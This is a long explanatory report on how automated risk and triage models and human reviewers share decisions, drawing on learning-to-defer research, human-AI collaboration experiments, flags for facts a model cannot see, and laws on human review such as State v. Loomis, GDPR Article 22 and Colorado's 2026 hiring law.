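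Dividing cases between a model and a person can be unfair even when each case goes to whichever seems more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag trained a model to flag abusive tweets, and its rate of wrongly flagging harmless tweets was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for others. The gap was 3 points for a simulated reviewer, but it grew to 45 points when a system divided the tweets between the two in this way. An agency therefore has to test the combined system, because adding a fair reviewer may not make it fairer.

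### What the system cannot see

When the system chooses whether to decide a case or hand it to a person, it has only the recorded facts, not the person's extra information. It can learn which kinds of cases people tend to know more about, but not that a particular case contains an unrecorded fact. Mozannar and Sontag call deciding when to defer without that extra information "the hard task".

Suppose a child-welfare hotline receives 1,000 reports that look identical in the county's data. The model's recommendation is right for 900 of them. In 40 of the 100 cases it gets wrong, the screener has heard something decisive on the phone, for example that a dangerous relative is staying with the family. She would decide all 40 of those cases correctly, and 800 of the other 960.

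If the system keeps all 1,000 reports, 900 decisions will be correct, compared with 840 if it hands them all to the screener. A system that has learned to defer will therefore keep them all, which is the right choice given the information it has. If the screener could overrule it in just those 40 cases, 940 decisions would be correct. No handover rule can achieve this, because the system can't distinguish those 40 reports from the other 960.

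A system's ability to hand over cases therefore cannot replace a person's ability to override it. A system that hands over few cases saves staff time because nobody looks at the rest, but then nobody can override its decisions on those cases. This is a small problem at the hotline, where the screener has already taken the call. It would be a large one in a hospital that let a model send patients home before anyone had spoken to them.

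Early experiments show what a system can learn about people's knowledge, but they made the task easier than it would be in practice. Madras and colleagues used real records of criminal defendants and a simulated judge. In one test, they made the judge unreliable about younger defendants, so that the judge was less accurate overall than the model. The system learned to hand over more of the older defendants, and the best combinations were more accurate than either the judge or the model alone. However, the simulated judge was also given information about whether the defendant later committed a violent crime. That is part of the outcome the model was trying to predict, and no real judge could know it.

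### Asking for a fact instead of a decision

Handing over the whole decision can also waste the model's information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) proves this with an example that fits emergency triage. Suppose a patient needs one of four treatments. The vital signs, which only the model has, rule out two of them. The patient's story, which only the nurse has heard, rules out a different pair. Either one alone has to guess between two treatments and will be right half the time, so no handover rule can do better than 50 percent. Together, these facts leave one treatment, so if the nurse types in what she heard, a model that uses both sets of facts will always be right.

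Real nurses can also read vital signs, so the gain would be smaller. But the radiologists who were shown an AI's predictions often combined them badly with their own opinions, which is a reason to let a model combine the two. Kuncel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about interviewers.

Pugnana and colleagues' method, learning to ask, trains one model on the recorded facts and another that also uses what the person provides. If staff have time for questions about only 10 percent of cases, the system should ask about the 10 percent where the answer is expected to reduce its loss most. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* discusses boundary regret, a way to rank cases by how much the answer would improve the decision. The system still chooses which cases to ask about from the recorded facts alone, so it can miss a patient who has told the nurse something alarming.

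A hospital may also have several people to consult and several ways to inform them. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train a system to choose both the expert and the information the expert receives. Suppose a nurse errs in 20 percent of a certain kind of case, or 8 percent with a blood test. A doctor errs in 12 percent, or 10 percent with the test. If an error counts as a penalty of 1, using the nurse's time adds 0.02, the doctor's time 0.06 and the test 0.05.

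| | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22 | 0.08 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.15 |
| Doctor | 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.18 | 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.21 |

The hospital should send these patients to the doctor unless the test is used, in which case the nurse is the better choice because the test helps her much more than it helps him.

### Limited time and changing skill

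Teaching a system whom to consult takes experts' time up front, because the usual methods need every expert's answer to every training case. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) ask at most one expert about each case and match the accuracy of the usual methods with less than 40 percent of the queries. This reduces the time experts spend on training the system, but not the time people spend reviewing cases once it is in use.

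A system can also keep learning while it is in use. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model that passes some questions to busy experts. The model gets feedback only on those questions, and the feedback arrives late. This is another form of the selective-labels problem. If the system decides every case of a certain kind itself, it gets no feedback on how people would have decided those cases. An agency could avoid this by sending people a small random sample of the cases the system would normally keep.

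People's skill can also change within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83 percent of the healthy cases early in the morning but only 72 percent by late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks how often a person has recently been right and hands over fewer cases as the person tires.

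The researchers tested the system partly on real labels from three people, who had each labeled 200 small pictures. It was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points more accurate than a system that ignored changes in skill, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. On chest X-rays, it raised the average AUC from 0.79 to 0.84, but the radiologist was simulated, and the researchers had exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart.

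Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely consults someone can't detect when that person recovers. They also warn that employers could use its records to monitor individual workers. They recommend that people stay able to override the system, because it takes over more cases when it rates a person as unreliable.

### What happens when the person is real

Researchers have tested few of these methods on people making decisions with the system. Instead, they often simulate people or reuse earlier answers from people who didn't know that a system would be choosing their cases. *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025) acknowledges that its experts were synthetic and lists fixed expert behavior as a usual assumption in the field. Montreuil and colleagues likewise assume that an expert always gives the same answer when shown the same information.

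The few experiments with real participants show that handover can change how people decide. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested 259 American clinicians on written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which call for different treatments. The clinicians decided three cases alone and then six with an AI. Some saw all the AI's predictions. For the others, the AI hid its wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

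On the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, the clinicians made the right treatment decision 62 percent of the time alone, but only 50 percent when they saw its predictions. Hiding the predictions restored some of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the message were more likely than those working alone to leave a patient who needed treatment untreated, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They had confirmed beforehand that the message gave no information about whether the patient had the condition, but some may still have taken it as a sign that nothing was wrong. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreating these patients may be more harmful than overtreating them.

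How a system announces a handover also matters. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reports experiments with wildlife-conservation data in which people were significantly more accurate when they knew the AI had deferred but could not see its prediction. The clinicians' results seem to conflict with this, perhaps because the clinicians could still see the AI's predictions for the patient's other conditions, which may have made the missing prediction seem meaningful.

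The mix of cases a system hands over can also affect the people who review them. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) applied three handover methods to chest X-rays, aiming to pass on about 10 percent of them. The methods passed on between 38 and 48 percent of the scans that showed a pneumothorax, a rare condition in which air collects around the lung. These scans would therefore make up a much larger share of a radiologist's cases than in ordinary work.

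Pesenti and colleagues tested how people respond to a lopsided mix of images by having 226 participants sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. Participants who got mostly one kind made more mistakes on that kind than those who got a balanced set. They seem to have expected a more even mix and begun to doubt their answers. Sorting galaxies takes no training, so radiologists might react differently.

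These effects matter because the handover rule relies on an estimate of the person's error rate. In the example with 200 complex cases, the person erred in 25 percent of them, and handing them over prevented 30 errors. If being handed these cases raised the person's error rate to 35 percent, the handover would prevent only 10 errors, and at 40 percent it would prevent none.

### Do people and models do better together?

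Many systems show a person the model's prediction in every case and leave the decision to them, rather than handing over only some cases. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

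The table gives the results as Hedges' g, which is much like Cohen's d. A positive number means that the combination did better.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
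| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and people using the AI with 69 percent. In experiments with the same design, people identified birds with 81 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and people using the AI with 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Explaining the AI's answers or stating its confidence made no significant difference.

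This is strong evidence against assuming that a person with the final say will improve on a good model. AI has become much more capable since 2023, so cases in which the AI does better alone have probably become more common. But the analysis did not compare experiments in which people knew something the AI didn't with those in which both had the same facts, and extra facts are the best reason to consult a screener or a triage nurse. It also provides little evidence about handover, because only three of the experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive, at 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

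### Why good probabilities are not enough

Losses like those in these experiments can occur even without human weaknesses such as trusting the AI too much or too little. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers a person and a model who both give calibrated probabilities, and a fixed rule that turns each pair of probabilities into a yes or a no. It proves that unless the rule follows the same party practically every time, in some situations it will be less accurate than the worse of the two.

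In an example with 100 patients, a model and a nurse each estimate the chance that a patient is seriously ill.

| Patients | Model's estimate | Nurse's estimate | Number seriously ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 80% | 40 |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 20 |
| 10 | 80% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 0 |

The model and the nurse are both calibrated. Each gives 50 patients an 80 percent chance of being ill, and 40 of them are ill. Each gives the other 50 a 40 percent chance, and 20 of them are ill. If each classifies anyone above 50 percent as ill, each is right about 70 patients.

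Following the nurse or the model, whichever is more confident, gets only 60 patients right, because the more confident one is wrong every time they disagree. Averaging the two estimates gives the same result. Calibration guarantees that 80 percent of the patients the nurse rates at 80 percent are ill, but it doesn't guarantee this for the subset where the model disagrees with her.

A hospital that kept records like this table could learn that patients are well whenever the nurse and the model disagree. It would then be right about 80 patients, more than either of them alone. The theorem doesn't rule out learning to defer, because that also depends on joint records. It shows that without them, a hospital can't count on combining the two judgments well unless it has some other assurance, such as that the nurse's and the model's errors are independent. They often aren't, because the nurse and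 the model judge the same patient from some of the same facts.

According to Peng and colleagues, a hospital can safely follow the model except when the nurse is certain. Being 95 percent sure is not enough, because most of her mistakes may be in the cases where she disagrees with the model. This supports Grove and Meehl's advice to make exceptions only in clear-cut cases.

In the theorem, however, someone who is certain is never wrong, whereas people often feel certain and are wrong. A hotline screener comes close to the theorem's standard when she closes a report because the child is already in custody, which anyone can check, but not when she closes one because the caller sounded spiteful, however sure she feels.

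## Can a system flag what it cannot measure, and will anyone act on the flag?

A child-welfare model cannot detect that a caller has mentioned a dangerous relative. Its developers know that the model does not use phone calls, so they can put a notice saying so beside every score. They can also have software search the case file for facts that the score does not use. These flags help only if the people who read them decide some cases better as a result.

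### Three kinds of flag

The simplest flag is a fixed notice of what the model's inputs leave out. Developers can write it once by comparing the list of inputs with the things staff normally consider. Such a notice could have helped Allegheny County's screeners, who were unsure which information the model had, according to Holstein and colleagues. But because the notice is the same every time, it can't show whether an omission matters in a particular case.

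A case-specific alert warns that a file contains something the score doesn't handle well. Software can raise one when very few past cases resemble the new one, or when several equally accurate models disagree about it, though the threshold for disagreement has to be high. The two admissions models that Lee and colleagues built disagreed so often that alerting on every disagreement would flag nearly three-quarters of the files.

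Another way to produce an alert is to give a language model the case notes and the list of inputs, and ask it to quote any relevant passage about something not on the list. The alert should include the page number so the reader can check the quote. This method can't find a fact that nobody wrote down.

The last kind of flag is a notice that the predicted outcome is only part of the decision's aim. Managers and lawyers have to write it, by comparing the outcome with the law's aims. In sentencing, for example, the notice should cover youth, which raises the risk of reoffending but which many people think also makes a person less to blame. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac of risk scores in felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores. A notice could explain that the score counts youth only against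 the defendant.

### A sample report

Suppose a parole board normally releases people whose risk of arrest within three years is below 25 percent, and it receives this report on an applicant.

> Martin Doyle, 58, has served 11 years of an 18-year sentence for armed robbery. His estimated chance of arrest within three years of release is 34 percent. The estimate uses only his age, criminal record, earlier paroles and work history. It leaves out his conduct in prison, his health, his plans for release and anything said at the hearing. A chaplain's note in his file (page 212) says that his older brother died in May, and court records (page 31) name the brother as his partner in all four of his robberies. The estimate does not use either fact. It also does not measure whether 11 years is enough punishment or whether there are grounds for mercy. The board must decide these questions itself.

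The board should use the list of omissions to decide what to find out, such as where Doyle will live and what his disciplinary record shows. The list is not a reason to discard the 34 percent estimate. If the model is calibrated, 34 percent of past prisoners with this score were arrested, and they too had prison records and release plans that the model left out. Doyle's prison record should therefore change the estimate only if it is unusually good or bad for someone with his score.

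For the alert about the brother, members should instead open pages 31 and 212 to check that the passages exist and mean what the alert implies. Then they should ask whether the brother's death could change the decision. His death would have to remove more than a quarter of the risk to bring the estimate from 34 percent to below 25. That is plausible if he planned the robberies, and less so if Doyle has also committed crimes alone. Each member should write down a revised estimate so that somebody can later compare it with what happened.

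The notice about punishment and mercy should not affect the risk estimate. A member who thinks 11 years is too short should vote against release and give that reason. A member who wants to show mercy can vote to release a man with a 34 percent risk and give mercy as the reason. If she lowers her estimate to 20 percent to justify her vote, nobody can check her forecasts or her use of mercy.

### Do reminders change decisions?

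Holstein and colleagues tested fixed notices about what a model lacked on 664 Americans who predicted house prices. For each house, participants saw the model's prediction and eight facts, three of which the model didn't have (the number of full bathrooms, the quality of the materials and the type of heating). Participants practiced on 12 houses, learning the true price after each, and then predicted the prices of 12 more without feedback. One group got no notice, a second got one before practicing, and a third saw one beside every house, with the missing facts highlighted.

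All three groups did better than the model alone, but the notices did not make people significantly more accurate.

| Notice | Average improvement on the model's error |
|---|---|
| None | $17,466 |
| Once, at the start | $15,560 |
| Beside every house | $20,226 |

The single notice increased errors among people with little experience of looking at houses. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the notice made them adjust their predictions without keeping in mind which facts were missing.

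The repeated notice did change how experienced people used the model. Without it, they tended to rely on their own reading of the facts, and one justified ignoring the model because it was missing information. With the notice beside every house, their predictions more closely followed a combination of the model's figure and the facts the model lacked. One participant described assuming that the figure reflected a house with average materials, then adjusting it up or down. Doyle's parole board should reason the same way about his conduct in prison.

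Participants may have gained little from the notices because they had only eight facts to consider and quick feedback about which ones mattered. A parole board has hundreds of pages to read, so a reminder could help it more. During practice, inexperienced participants who had seen a notice tried to use the type of heating, which added almost nothing to the prediction, and stopped once feedback showed that it didn't help. A parole board would wait years for such feedback, which would make it harder to learn how much weight an omission deserves. Its notice should therefore list only omissions that somebody has reason to think are important.

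### Structured judgment and recorded reasons

Forensic psychologists developed structured professional judgment as a compromise between formulas and unaided opinion. One widely used example is the HCR-20, a guide to assessing the risk of violence. An evaluator rates 20 factors, such as earlier violence and lack of insight, and notes anything else that matters about the person. The evaluator then rates the overall risk as low, moderate or high without using a formula.

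*Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients* (Douglas, Ogloff and Hart, 2003) tested this with 100 patients released into the community. The evaluators' overall ratings improved on the prediction from adding up the 20 factors, which suggests they noticed something the sum did not capture. A much larger review, *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders* (Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, 2009), was less favorable. It pooled 118 samples and found that structured judgment was more accurate than unaided judgment but less accurate than formulas. As in hiring, people seem to be better at collecting facts than at combining them.

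An agency can also ask for a written reason whenever someone departs from the score. A reason like "Brother died, page 212" is useful because a supervisor can check it, unlike boilerplate such as "All circumstances considered." Useful reasons also let the agency learn which kinds of override work. Suppose a board releases 100 men, each with a 34 percent predicted risk of arrest, and cites a change in circumstances for 50 of them and remorse for the other 50. If the overrides added nothing, about 17 men in each group would be arrested. If 10 are arrested in the first group and 18 in the second, the board has some evidence that it judges circumstances well, but none that it judges remorse well.

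Requiring reasons only for overrides makes it easier to follow the score than to reject it. Some Allegheny screeners already followed it against their own judgment, for fear of seeming not to use the tool. Asking for a short reason whether staff follow or override the score would remove part of that pressure. Staff may also exercise their discretion in parts of the work where nobody asks for reasons. Lee and colleagues cite research by Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin in a police department and a criminal court, where algorithms tended to shift discretion to less visible parts of the work.

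The agency should also check who benefits from overrides. According to Lee and colleagues, a study by Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the recommended bail terms with harsher ones for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

### Can a language model notice what is missing?

Finding the chaplain's note on page 212 mostly requires reading, which language models do well. Noticing that the file contains no release plan, or that two aims conflict, is harder.

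*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested a simple version of the first problem. It gave models problems that lacked one necessary fact and asked them to choose the question that would supply it. The models did well on grade-school mathematics but were right only 40 to 50 percent of the time on logic and planning. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions they should have declined to answer, some because information was missing. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24 percent worse at declining, on average.

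Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, and neither used case files. An agency can run a more relevant test on its own closed cases by deleting an important document, such as a medical report, from some files and measuring how often the current model flags the gap. It should also leave other files complete to measure how often the model flags a gap that isn't there.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (2025) compared how 12 leading models responded when two legitimate principles conflicted. The models differed significantly in more than 70,000 cases. This suggests that an agency shouldn't let one model settle such a conflict, because a different model might settle it the other way. The finding doesn't show whether a model would warn a parole board about the conflict, but an agency could use disagreement between models as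 an alert, by asking several what they would do and passing the file to a person when their answers differ. The alert should describe the conflict without recommending an answer.

### How flags fail

Staff stop paying attention to alerts if most are useless. Suppose 20 of 1,000 parole files contain a decisive fact that the score doesn't use. A broad search finds 18 of them and raises 100 false alarms, so 15 percent of its alerts are genuine. A narrow search finds 13 and raises 10 false alarms, so 57 percent are genuine. If staff check every alert from the narrow search but only half of those from the broad one, they will find 13 decisive facts with the narrow search and about nine with the broad one.

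Hospitals have long experience of this problem, because their software warns doctors about possible mistakes in prescriptions. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, examined 157,483 warnings and found that prescribers had overridden just over half. They reviewed a sample of these overrides and judged about half appropriate. The share was 92 percent for warnings about allergies but only 12 percent for warnings about patients' kidneys. A hospital that counted only how often doctors overrode warnings would miss this difference. Hospitals should cut back the allergy warnings and find out why doctors override the kidney warnings.

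A score can also draw attention away from the caveat beside it, because readers can compare "34 percent" with a threshold but can't do the same with "does not measure mercy." Lee and colleagues cite laboratory experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which risk scores changed how much weight people gave to risk compared with other considerations. This change could work against a policy's goals even when the scores made people's predictions more accurate. To counter this, board members could record their views on punishment and mercy before they see the score.

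Flags can also serve mainly to protect the agency. If Doyle commits another robbery, the developer can point to the notice and the agency can point to the board, which had the chance to read it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the board's position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. This is a particular danger when the list of warnings is too long for anyone to investigate. An agency that issues an alert should also decide who must respond and give that person time to do so.

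### What the law requires

The best-known legal rule about warnings comes from Wisconsin. Eric Loomis, arrested in connection with a drive-by shooting in 2013, denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge mentioned his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, when sentencing him to six years in prison. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores.

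Under the ruling, any report that gives a judge COMPAS scores must warn that the company keeps its method secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised questions about whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. The report must also say that the tool needs regular updating and that its developers did not design it for sentencing. These warnings are poor because they are the same for every defendant, so a judge can't tell from them whether a particular score is too high or too low, let alone by how much.

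The ruling places stronger limits on the decision itself. A judge may not use the score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. (In Louisiana, by contrast, a TIGER score alone can rule out a parole hearing.) But a judge can usually find other reasons. Loomis's judge said Loomis would have received the same sentence without the scores, and no one can check a claim like that from a single case.

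European law focuses on the person who decides. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorizes. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A separate EU directive applies a similar rule to parole.

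Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve every score. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision-making under the GDPR*, the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, companies could avoid Article 22 by describing the score as mere preparation. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

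After this ruling, a person's final signature isn't enough to take a score outside Article 22. Whether the article applies depends on how heavily the lender relies on the score. The court did not say how to measure that reliance. One way would be to check how often the lender departed from the score when the file contained strong evidence against it.

As of December 2026, Article 22 still applies in its original form, but it may change. The European Commission proposed revising it as part of the Digital Omnibus package. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights group EDRi, found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop that revision. On October 21, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position. This position is for negotiations with the other EU institutions, as White explains in *EU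 member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, and is not a new law.

The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR by regulating how developers design AI systems. Article 14 requires them to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. The high-risk list includes tools for hiring, university admissions and emergency triage.

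These duties are not yet in force. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the systems on that list. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The same regulation weakened a duty that already applied. Employers had to ensure that staff who use AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to help staff understand it.

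In the United States, Colorado has one of the most detailed legal definitions of human review, and it covers job applicants. According to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, the governor signed the law in May 2026, but it applies only to decisions made from January 1, 2027.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires an employer that rejects someone partly because of an automated tool to explain the tool's role within 30 days. The applicant can then correct factual errors in the data and request "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained in how to review the decision, have the power to override it, and have access to information about the tool's limitations, the categories of its inputs and the main factors behind the result. They must consider the available primary evidence and not default to the tool's output. The law therefore requires something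 close to a fixed notice of the tool's limitations, but not an alert about a specific case.

Under the law, the rejected applicant starts the review, so it can uncover some omissions that no alert can detect. An applicant who knows that the tool missed two years of relevant work can say so, even if no document in the file mentions it. But this helps only rejected applicants who realize that something is missing and take the trouble to ask.

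The law also has a large loophole, since employers owe this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If a firm rejects 5,000 applicants a month and 10 percent of them request review, the 500 cases would take 250 hours at half an hour each, or the time of about one and a half full-time employees. The firm might call that unreasonable, or spend only three minutes on each case. Colorado's attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, has to issue rules by January 1 and could clarify the phrase. The law covers fields including health care and public benefits, but not parole.

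### Can reviewers do what these laws ask?

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks many such laws mistakenly assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that they all depend on this assumption, and that the evidence suggests it is false. People often rely on bad recommendations and override good ones, and warning them about automation bias doesn't make them immune to it.

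His second argument is that ineffective review is worse than no review because it makes a faulty tool look safe. An agency may then adopt a tool that it could not otherwise justify. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

Some of the research that Lee and colleagues describe supports Green. In a study by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations, where intervention matters most. Working conditions also make oversight harder. In *Green*, Hindi (2025) quotes him as saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

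Defenders of human review can reply that these failures reflect how agencies set up the work, not a fixed limit on what people can do. Allegheny's screeners often compensated for scores that a software fault had made too low, and they could open the original records. In the Colorado child-welfare trial, teams that discussed each report together seem to have made children safer when they could see a score. Lee and colleagues also cite a randomized trial of student advising at Georgia State University, in which about two-thirds of advisers' interventions were plausibly based on context that the algorithm lacked. That finding doesn't show whether the advisers used the context well.

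These examples show that people can sometimes review a score usefully. They are weaker evidence for a general legal duty, because a law can require a reviewer without providing the time, records and colleagues that made these cases work. Colorado's hiring law requires reviewers to have authority, training and evidence, but sets no minimum time per case and no test of whether they catch mistakes.

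Green's proposal leaves room for effective human review. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that case. This would put the burden of proof on the agency, whereas most current laws are based on the assumption that a reviewer will help.

An agency could produce some of that evidence by testing its reviewers on closed cases. It could give each reviewer 100 files, 20 of which contain a deliberately wrong score and a document that reveals the error. If a reviewer corrects 16 of the 20 and changes only four of the other 80 scores, the review is probably worth having. If she corrects five and changes 20 of the others, she does no better than someone who changes a quarter of the scores at random. The agency could repeat the test with less time per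 file to find out how fast reviewers can work before they stop catching errors.

An agency could test the flags on closed cases by showing them to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers and comparing how many errors each half corrects. Using closed cases avoids hiding a real alert from a board that is deciding whether to release someone. Reviewers may try harder when they know they are being tested, so the agency should also have a second panel recheck a random sample of live decisions before they take effect.
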